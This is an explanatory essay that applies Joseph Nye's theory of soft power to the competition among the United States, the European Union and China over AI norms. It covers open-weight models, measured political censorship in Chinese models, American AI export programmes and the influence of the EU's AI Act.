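# Joseph Nye's soft power and the contest over democratic and authoritarian AI norms

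## What did Nye mean by soft power, and what counts as soft power in AI?

Soft power is the ability to get preferred outcomes through attraction rather than through threats, force or payment, which are the means of hard power. The American political scientist Joseph Nye (1937–2025) coined the term in 1990 and refined it until his death. He taught at Harvard, served as dean of its Kennedy School of Government, and held security and intelligence posts under Presidents Carter and Clinton.

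Analysts and officials now use the idea of soft power to explain a contest over artificial intelligence. The United States, the European Union and China each want other countries to adopt their AI norms, meaning shared expectations about how people should build, use and govern AI, whether or not they are written into law. Supporters of "democratic AI" say that it protects individual rights and accountable government, and they call AI that serves state control "authoritarian", though people disagree about where to draw the line. The instruments range from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to the EU's AI Act and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. People call all of this soft power, but some of the influence comes from low prices, a large market or the difficulty of switching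 suppliers, and distinguishing these from soft power requires a stricter definition than people usually use.

### An argument about American decline

Nye came to the idea of soft power through a debate over whether the United States was finished as the leading power. As Tábor and Jenne point out in *Stretching the 'Soft Power' Concept from Washington to Beijing*, the preface of *Bound to Lead*, the 1990 book that introduced the term, begins "Americans are worried about national decline." The historian Paul Kennedy had written a best-seller arguing that the country suffered from "imperial overstretch". Many people believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in arms and Japan in wealth.

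Nye answered partly with economic figures. In *Soft Power* (1990), a magazine article drawn from the book, he granted that the American share of world output had fallen from more than a third after the Second World War to a little over a fifth in the 1980s. But the starting figure was artificially high because the war had strengthened the United States while weakening the other great powers, and since the mid-1970s the share had held steady at an average of 23%. The other part of his answer was that such figures leave out the influence a country gains by attracting and persuading people. In his collected essays, *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023), Nye recalls that his account still seemed incomplete without this influence after he had gone through America's military and economic resources.

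Nye first called soft power "co-optive power". In his 1990 article, he wrote that it occurs "when one country gets other countries to want what it wants", and he compared it to the power of parents who have shaped a teenager's beliefs and so need to give fewer orders. Later in the article, he described it more broadly as a country's ability to arrange a situation so that others define their own interests in ways that suit it.

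The most important remark for AI in that article is that if a state can establish international norms "consistent with its society", "it is less likely to have ..." Nye's example was the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose liberal, free-market principles largely matched American practice already. In AI, governments might come to expect every developer to publish its safety tests, or they might instead expect developers to clear a model's political content with a regulator before release. Whichever norm prevails, a country whose law already requires it can carry on as before, while a country whose law is built around the other must rewrite its statutes and its companies must rework their products. The country that set the norm also doesn't need to threaten others each time a new case comes up.

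Nye's 1990 article is looser than this suggests. Under the same heading, he counted multinational corporations as a source of co-optive power and quoted the scholar Susan Strange on foreign firms' awareness that the American market is "the biggest prize". A firm that follows American rules to keep selling to Americans is responding to an inducement, which is hard power under Nye's later definition because that definition excludes payment from soft power. The later definition is better suited to AI, where so much depends on access to markets.

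### From resource to result

In his 2004 book *Soft Power*, Nye named a country's culture, political values and foreign policies as the three sources of its soft power. In a talk on the book, *Soft Power* (2004), he said that political values such as democracy and human rights can attract others "when we live up to them", and that foreign policies can do so when others see them as legitimate, which is more likely when a government has consulted the people the policy affects.

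These are resources, and having them is not yet power. The proof of power, in Nye's words, lies in "the ability to change the behavior of states", and the question to put to any resource is "Power for what?" Spelled out, his account requires four things to happen in order:

1. People abroad notice a resource.
2. It attracts a particular audience.
3. That audience's preferences change.
4. Its government acts differently as a result.

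Nye's best example shows the chain running in reverse, with a loss of soft power leading to a decision against the United States. In 2003 the United States planned to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south by moving its Fourth Infantry Division through Turkey. Nye said in a talk that Turkish ministers were perhaps ready to agree, but parliament refused because Turks had come to dislike American policy so much and saw so little legitimacy in it. The division had to go by sea, through the Suez Canal and up the Gulf, so it arrived late and the army had fewer troops in places like the Sunni Triangle. The audience in this case was Turkish voters and their deputies, whose dislike of American policy led to parliament's refusal. Nye notes that Washington found it far easier to get bases in authoritarian Uzbekistan for the war in Afghanistan. A dictator can often ignore whether his people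 like a foreign country, so in a dictatorship the chain tends to break between the change in public preference and the government's decision.

Admiration can also fail to give a country influence. In the 1980s people widely admired Japan's factories, and companies elsewhere copied their methods. The copying cut into Japan's market power, so the admiration left Japan worse off. According to the historian Martin Kramer (2026), people in the Middle East might admire American technology and culture while American policies remained intensely unpopular, and the attraction did not necessarily become influence. A high download count or a fashionable chatbot may likewise bring a country no diplomatic advantage.

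Nye did not expect every effect of soft power to be as sharp as the Turkish one. He borrowed Arnold Wolfers's distinction between "possession goals", which are specific things a country wants, and "milieu goals", which concern the general environment it lives in. Nye argued that soft power does less than hard power to prevent an attack or police a border, but more to promote open markets or human rights. Shaping AI norms is a milieu goal, so it is well suited to soft power. The fourth step is also hard to observe as a result, because a norm spreads through many small decisions over years.

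### Sharp power, and where persuasion stops

In December 2017, Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig of the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation that supports democracy abroad, argued in the foundation's *The Meaning of Sharp Power* that reliance on Nye's soft power paradigm had made democracies complacent about what Russia and China were doing inside them. They proposed the term "sharp power" for influence by authoritarian states that works through covert manipulation, censorship or distorted information rather than open attraction. The foundation's *What Is 'Sharp Power'?* (2018) says these methods "pierce, penetrate, and perforate" the political and information environments of the countries they target. Walker has not softened his position since. In Democracy Paradox's *Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power* (2026), he stressed the sustained investments that the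 large authoritarian powers have made.

Nye accepted the term "sharp power" and classed it as a type of hard power. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, he replied that soft power differs in its openness and its "limits on deliberate deception". He used two Chinese broadcasters as examples. When Xinhua, the official news agency, broadcasts openly in another country, its audience knows the source and can discount the message accordingly. Nye considered this soft power and thought democracies should tolerate it. China Radio International, by contrast, covertly backed 33 radio stations in 14 countries, according to Nye's 2018 column in Asia Times. Even if the programmes were identical, a listener who took the station for a local one could not allow for the source, and so would not have freely agreed to be persuaded by Beijing.

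Government-funded influence can be either soft or sharp power. Nye thought the BBC, which has government backing, was independent enough to stay credible. China supported some 500 Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture at foreign universities, and he would have treated one as sharp power only when it tried to infringe academic freedom. He also counted the CIA's covert support for the Congress for Cultural Freedom during the Cold War as sharp power. Walker and Ludwig use the term only for authoritarian states, so "deception" is the better word when democracies are included.

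*The Economist* had stretched the term sharp power to cover "subversion, bullying and pressure", but Nye classed China's open punishment of Norway over Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize as economic hard power. He added that it undercut China's attempts to attract others.

For an AI policy, the main question is what influenced the other side's choice. If a health ministry adopts a foreign company's language model for its hospitals, we can look for the reason by imagining that one possible influence was absent and asking whether the ministry would still have chosen the model.

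- **Attraction:** the ministry would pick this model at the same price as its rivals, because it admires the model or the way the supplier's country runs AI.
- **Payment:** it would pick another if the discount, the loan or the promised market access disappeared.
- **Threat:** it would pick another if it no longer feared a tariff, a sanction or a cut-off.
- **Dependence:** it would like to leave, but its records, software and staff training are all tied to the supplier.
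- **Deception:** it would pick another if it knew who stood behind the model or what the supplier had hidden.

The test is based on how influence works, whatever the instrument. The political scientist Daniel Nexon gives the reason in Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025). He argues that everyday talk of hard and soft power confuses the type of capability with the logic of its use, when armed forces can attract and cultural resources can coerce. Similarly, a shipment of chips may win admiration, and a speech about shared values may carry a threat.

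Most real cases will fit more than one category, and the fit can change over time. Nye observed that a Chinese aid package may look benign and attractive until the terms turn sour, as they did over a port in Sri Lanka. A ministry that freely chose its AI model in the first year may find by the fifth that leaving is no longer practical. The supplier's government then has another source of power. Nye wrote in 1990 that when two states depend on each other unequally, the less vulnerable one can draw power from subtle threats to the relationship.

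### Can attraction be coerced?

Nye's concept assumes that attraction is voluntary. The political theorist Steven Lukes had long argued that power works most effectively when it shapes people's wants, so that they never think to object. If so, "getting others to want what you want" looks more like a thorough form of domination than a gentle alternative to it. Janice Bially Mattern went further in the journal *Millennium* in 2005. She argued that attraction comes from "representational force", a nonphysical form of coercion that speakers exercise through language. Scholars tend to assume either that attraction is natural or that persuasive argument creates it, and she held that neither assumption makes sense in world politics. On her account, soft power continues hard power by different means. For example, a diplomat might tell a small country that only friends of autocracy would decline to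 join a pact on democratic AI, and the country might then sign and say that it shares the pact's values.

Nye conceded some of this in the 2018 column. He wrote that all persuasion involves framing, which "limits voluntarism, as do structural features of the social environment," and he accepted that extreme deception is coercive because it prevents meaningful choice. In a retrospective, *Soft power* (2021), he returned to coercion and voluntarism, again using sharp power as the illustration, and acknowledged that people live in a web of inherited social forces. Nye also held that it is "not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms", and he regularly cited Osama bin Laden, who neither paid nor threatened the September 11 hijackers, as someone who had soft power.

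So voluntariness comes in degrees, and the reply works well for the secret radio stations. It is weaker against Bially Mattern's kind of case. The diplomat in the illustration above hides nothing, so a test of openness will not detect the pressure, which comes from the damage that refusing would do to the country's reputation. Under the five questions, that pressure is detectable only if loss of standing counts as a threat, which it probably should.

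### Can anyone measure it?

The other persistent criticism is that the concept is too vague to be useful. Bakalov (2019), in *Whither Soft Power?*, observed that research on soft power had grown rapidly but produced little agreement. *Power, Soft or Deep?* (2017) describes the concept as too unclear for much analytical work and draws on Lukes for a better one. When a general asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, what he thought of soft power, Rumsfeld said he did not know what it meant.

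A sharper version of the charge is that nothing could count against the idea. Its defenders can credit soft power when a friendly country goes along with Washington, and when the country refuses, they can say that soft power was too weak or that its effect is diffuse and will show up later. Nye's account of Turkey in 2003 has a related problem. It does not separate dislike of the war from dislike of America, and deputies who disliked the war itself would have voted no however much they liked America.

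In 2021, Nye partly dismissed the question of definition, saying that power of every kind is a contested concept, that no single definition satisfies everyone, and that he had never claimed to have invented behaviour "as old as human history". His earlier work contains a better answer. In 2004 he wrote that attraction produces results only when cultures are fairly similar, receivers are willing, and power in the target country is widely spread. These claims can be proved wrong, because they predict that an unpopular America will do worse in a democracy than in a dictatorship. That happened in Turkey and Uzbekistan, but Nye picked those two cases afterwards, so they are weak evidence.

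Nye was modest about measurement. He called opinion polls "a good first approximation" of how attractive a country is, provided that they agree with one another and over time. In Indonesia, three-quarters of people said in 2000 that they were attracted to the United States, but only 15% did by May 2003. Such polls measure attraction, the second step of the chain, as do the popular rankings. In 2018 Nye cited China's 25th place among 30 countries in one of these rankings as a sign that its spending of about $10 billion a year had bought little. By his own standard, a ranking cannot show that; one would have to name a decision that China wanted from some government and did not get.

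### Whose values?

Eric X. Li, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, objects to soft power on political grounds, arguing that the concept made liberal values look universal. In Foreign Policy's *The Rise and Fall of Soft Power* (2018), he describes how the number of market capitalist economies grew from over 40 to nearly 100 as countries gave up their old arrangements for "one new system". Li calls this "the great conversion", though he says Nye "might have called it soft power".

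Li's criticism does not apply to Nye's definition. Nye said that soft power is not a normative concept, and he credited the early postwar Soviet Union with a good deal of it because of communist ideology and the myth of its inevitability. He also counted China's success in lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty as a source of attraction. The criticism applies better to Nye's examples. He repeatedly listed democracy, human rights and a free civil society as sources of attraction, and he regularly advised Chinese officials to loosen the Party's control over their society. When he said this at Peking University's School of Marxism, the dean thanked him and told the students that his use of the concept was "overly political". An analysis of AI should keep Nye's definition without assuming which values attract. A government that copies China's AI rules because it admires how China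 has used AI to deliver public services has responded to soft power as much as one that admires American free speech.

### Nye on AI, and his last articles

Nye left it to others to apply soft power to AI. A 2020 essay in his collected volume mentions AI once, listing it with cyber threats, climate change and pandemics as something future presidents will have to respond to. In a 2024 article about AI, he treated it as a security problem and did not discuss soft power. This is a little surprising, because in 2004 he had named Microsoft, along with Hollywood, Harvard and Michael Jordan, as a producer of American soft power. He warned then that such producers do not work for the government and that the appeal they create may run against official policy, a warning that fits AI companies well.

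In the spring of 2025, about two weeks before he died, Nye finished an article, *The late Joseph S Nye on what "soft power" means* (2025). In it he accused Donald Trump of undercutting American soft power by abolishing the aid agency USAID, silencing the broadcaster Voice of America, threatening allies and belittling climate change. He wrote that China "stands ready to fill the vacuum". He did not think such losses had to be permanent. The United States had squandered its appeal through the Vietnam War and won much of it back within a decade, helped by reforms in Congress and a civil society that could criticise its own government.

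In *The Future of American Soft Power*, which Social Europe published on 19 May 2025, after his death, Nye again divided power into sticks, carrots and honey. He conceded that hard power usually wins in the short term, but thought soft power often prevails over the long term. He recalled Stalin mockingly asking how many divisions the Pope had, and noted that the papacy has outlasted the Soviet Union. He warned that Trump risked handing America's role to China. Under Nye's own chain, American unpopularity would not be enough for that, because China would still have to attract particular audiences and change what their governments do.

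## Do freely downloadable AI models win a country influence?

Chinese AI companies have already won over software developers by giving away open-weight models, which users can retrain for their own purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models and sell access over the internet. In the July 2025 Foreign Affairs article *China's Overlooked AI Strategy*, the policy analysts Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen argued that giving models away also serves the Chinese state. They treat models such as DeepSeek's R1 as a challenge to American influence as well as to American companies. The idea is that a country earns goodwill when it gives away something valuable that its rival charges for.

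In *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (2025), a collection of short pieces by five experts, Daniels added that Beijing seemed intent on building its technology into the developing world's AI systems. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), Daniels and Dohmen advised Washington to support American open models, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. Much of what they praise in open models, such as low barriers and easy customisation, explains why people adopt them but not why those people would think better of China.

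The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, counts AI models alongside films as a source of soft power. In a talk to Hollywood film-makers, reported in Gardels's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, he said that a model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the nation that made it. He also worried that companies everywhere would build on a Chinese supply chain, leaving America with less say over how the technology develops. His comparison with films concerns soft power in Nye's sense, but his supply-chain worry concerns dependence, because a company can rely on Chinese models and still dislike China.

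### From Llama to Kimi K3

The American company Meta was the early leader in open weights. It released the weights of its Llama models, and many Chinese labs at first built on them, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In January 2025, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, even though the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The chip designer Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US stock market history.

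Alibaba's Qwen models, in development long before R1, became the ones developers adapt most often. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2025. By the end of that year, Qwen had more adapted versions there than Llama.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai, and released the weights on 27 July. In *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Lim and Wen (2026) report that delegates crowded Moonshot's booth and that Xi Jinping, attending for the first time, pledged to provide AI as an "international public good". They also caution that China's openness and America's secrecy did not necessarily arise by geopolitical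 design. Companies have their own reasons for releasing or withholding models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026, and a firm that spends that much will want a return.

### What the adoption figures count

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Luong put the number of derivatives at just over 100,000 at the end of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen.

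A download count records how often computers fetched a file, not how many people use it. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds thirty downloads a month and no users, while a hospital that downloads a model once and uses it to serve thousands of patients adds one. The number of derivatives is a better sign of how much people have built on a model, but it includes merged models and compressed copies as well as models retrained for a purpose. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on the site was a small one from ByteDance, built on Qwen, that writes captions for videos, and it seems unlikely to have improved anyone's opinion of China.

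Evidence of actual use is patchier. Ng says that people across Africa use Chinese models far more than American ones, but he gives no figures. Luong repeats a rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but this is one venture capitalist's impression, not a survey result. The best-documented cases are large American companies. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, though much of the use was hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the report's three examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

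The committees attribute this adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two scored the same on a composite index of ability. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. If it would switch to an equally good American model at the same price, the influence comes from price. If it would stay because Qwen is easier to adapt, it is attracted to a product, and Beijing gains soft power only if some of Airbnb's regard for that product extends to China.

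### Free weights and the stack around them

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the weights themselves matter less than what a user has to buy next. An AI service needs a stack of chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications. A government gets the model free but must pay for the rest, which Chinese companies are keen to sell. Over time, the government retrains models, builds software tools and develops its engineers' skills around one family of models, which makes switching more expensive. It also comes to need the next release, which only the supplier can provide.

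Sharma's precedent is telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without requiring the country to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much leverage that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei to regain some. The United States set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, but approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of China using a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. Sharma thinks China's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to.

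She finds the same pattern starting in AI. Alibaba gives Qwen away to draw customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, although Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026.

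Sharma's argument that adopting Chinese weights leads to adopting a Chinese stack is doubtful. A model that runs on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre earns Huawei nothing, and Sharma notes that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. She also concedes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases, and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter is still only "a shopper". Her argument is therefore a forecast, which would gain support if governments stopped mixing suppliers because switching had become too difficult.

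Several kinds of influence were at work in Malaysia in 2025. Officials announced a "sovereign AI" system, meaning one under national control, that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day, amid American pressure.

Malaysia's choice of DeepSeek seems to have reflected both attraction and price. Sharma quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", which is a reason to want one whatever its price, but she also cites the view that developing countries simply pick the cheapest. The attraction was to autonomy, which an equally open American model would also have offered. The Huawei chips would have brought a risk of dependence, because hardware and the engineers trained on it are harder to replace than a downloaded model, but the retraction came before any dependence could form. That retraction was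 a response to American pressure, which outweighed any goodwill DeepSeek had earned. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could breach American export rules, and Malaysia needs American chips and trade.

### Do the models carry their makers' values?

Ng's argument holds only if Chinese models give politically slanted answers and those answers change what people think. The evidence for slant is good. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and to several versions of GPT and Llama. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while GPT and Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. A model's country of origin mattered more than whether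 the question was in Chinese or English, so a shortage of frank Chinese-language text cannot fully explain the differences.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI is hardly a neutral judge, since the White House had told it to look for Party talking points in Chinese models, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, which avoids any filter DeepSeek applies on its website, so the slant must lie in the weights.

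Users can train out much of the slant. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as the original. Free release therefore gives China less control over its models' answers abroad than a closed service would. But somebody has to notice the slant and pay to remove it. A company that uses Qwen to answer questions about refunds has no reason to, and its customers may not know that the model is Chinese. If a customer who doesn't know this asks about Taiwan, the slanted answer comes from a hidden source and so fails Nye's test of openness.

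Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, replies that models everywhere carry such an imprint. He told Gardels that China might censor criticism of the Party, while Western models hold back on race and gender and models in the Islamic world would censor blasphemy. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, partly supports him. They asked a range of models to describe roughly 4,000 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. The results varied with the models' region of origin and the language of the prompt, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

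Lee is right that no model is neutral, but Pan and Xu's results are evidence that the slants are not all equivalent. Those results concern refusals and factual errors on matters where the state punishes dissent, while Buyl and colleagues mostly measured how warmly a model describes people. American users can also choose between American models that disagree, whereas every Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public at home has to satisfy the same government.

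It is much less clear whether slant in a model's answers changes readers' minds. Pan and Xu, CAISI, and Buyl and colleagues all measured what models write, without testing its effect on what readers believe.

How much a chatbot's slanted answers or refusals influence people probably depends on the subject. People who ask about a dispute in their own country can hear other views every day and may discount a slanted answer. Someone in Lagos who asks about Xinjiang may know little about it and never check the answer. If the chatbot refuses to answer, that person has no claim to dispute.

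### Washington's answer

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House called for leading open models "founded on American values" and said that such models have geostrategic value. OpenAI released an open-weight model two weeks later. But Gardels reports that Ng told an audience in 2026 that China leads the world in open-weight models, although the best American closed models remain ahead of China's. In November the House committees concluded that America still lacks an open alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

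Washington is also considering ways to keep Chinese models out. Sharma reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The House committees want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. These American companies are arguing for a policy that suits Chinese labs, but they are doing so to keep their own costs down and protect their products, and may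 have no liking for Beijing.

In June 2026 the American government did more than anyone to make open weights attractive, by restricting access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the stronger Claude Mythos 5. The government feared that hackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not practically sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

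The restrictions ended within three weeks. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 was widely available again, but that it was restoring Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations approved by the federal government. Ng thinks the episode showed the world that America can "yank access" and pushed many governments towards open-weight models. He doesn't say how many changed course, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A foreign ministry that admired Claude on 11 June had learned two days later that it could still lose access, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

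### Will Beijing keep the weights flowing?

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about curbing overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Xi encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai that month, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he gave equal weight to security and control.

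On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that they could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. The proposal includes broad exemptions. The commerce ministry told Xie and Huang (2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*) that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services, but installing one on servers abroad would count as an export. Members of WAICO would get easier terms for some kinds of cooperation.

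One part took effect at once. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's Announcement 48, requires companies to register before they transfer the listed technologies or license them for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

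So far, Beijing has required licences for open releases but has not banned them. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. But the exemption for online services favours access that a government can cut off later. Sharma's adopters, who need the next release more than the last one, would have to rely on Beijing to keep granting licences.

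## What do Washington, Brussels and Beijing offer other governments?

A company can download Kimi K3 without dealing with any government, but a health ministry that wants data centres, trained staff or a say in international rules usually has to deal with another government. Washington offers to sell other governments a complete AI system, with American diplomats helping to close the deal. Brussels offers foreign companies a market of about 450 million people if they follow EU rules, and offers foreign parliaments a law to copy. Beijing offers training, technology and membership of a new organisation.

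### The American stack

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. The aims are American leadership and less reliance abroad on AI from foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department invited groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, and received 78 proposals by the June 2026 deadline, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that one official said this was three times what the department had expected, though officials also worried that they had too few staff to sell the packages.

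On 16 November the department picked 33 groups for the scheme, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" from which American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers. The groups can also get faster export-control reviews, priority access to federal financing and help from American officials in talks with foreign governments. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. The list is therefore not evidence that any foreign government wants to buy.

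The US government argues that American leadership depends on exports. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the programme, said in a US Department of Commerce statement that it would help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values". Buying can also be reasonable for other governments. A ministry with few engineers may prefer one group of suppliers that is responsible for the whole system, and American companies make the best chips and the strongest models.

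Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that America must supply with every layer of AI technology before China does. It compares the likely result to the long dominance of Microsoft Office, which customers found hard to leave. The criticism is largely right about the inducements. Federal financing is a form of payment, and a faster export review is an odd inducement because the same government imposed the controls that make the review necessary. But the criticism predates the second route, for single deals, that the department opened on 30 November. Under this route, companies need to supply only the layers that the buyer wants, so a government could buy American chips and run someone else's model on them.

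Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will simply approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If so, it would add little to American influence of any kind.

The State Department runs a related coalition, Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. In August the department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Two of these partners are Gulf monarchies, so members evidently do not have to be democracies. Distance from China matters more. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment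 before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and in November 2025 Washington let it buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. G42 may well admire American technology, but it also had a large financial incentive to remove the Chinese equipment.

### Why companies follow European rules

People often confuse two academic ideas about European influence with soft power. The first is normative power, which the political scientist Ian Manners defined in *Normative Power Europe* (2002) as the ability to shape what counts as "normal" in international relations. His main example was the EU's campaign against the death penalty, which it pursued even in countries where it had little to gain materially. Some of the ways he thought norms spread, such as imitation of Europe's example, count as attraction under Nye's definition, while those that work through trade, aid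 and the conditions for joining the EU count as payment.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for something that needs no admiration at all. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules in Europe. If making two versions of its product costs more than making one, it follows those rules everywhere. Having borne the expense, it may then ask its own government to impose the same rules on its local rivals. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

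- The market is large.
- Its regulators are capable.
- Its rules are strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- The company cannot cheaply split its product or conduct between markets.

Companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million customers will follow its rules equally faithfully whether they like them or detest them, so market size is not the same as attraction. Without those customers, only the companies that like the rules might keep following them.

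The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Bradford's fifth condition holds only partly. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, but keeping a product out of Europe is easy. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

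Copying by foreign parliaments is better evidence of attraction, since a legislature can usually ignore a foreign law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk one and covers areas such as health care, hiring and lending. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But it omits the EU's bans, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU law. Its extra safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its most powerful models. Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, also sorts systems by risk and requires checks on high-risk ones before use.

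South Korea and Vietnam seem to have liked the structure of the European law more than its strictness. Some of the appeal may be convenience, because Korean exporters have to learn the European categories anyway and a finished text saves drafting time. Still, the EU did not force either country to borrow from its law, and their choice to do so is the closest thing to soft power in the EU's record on AI.

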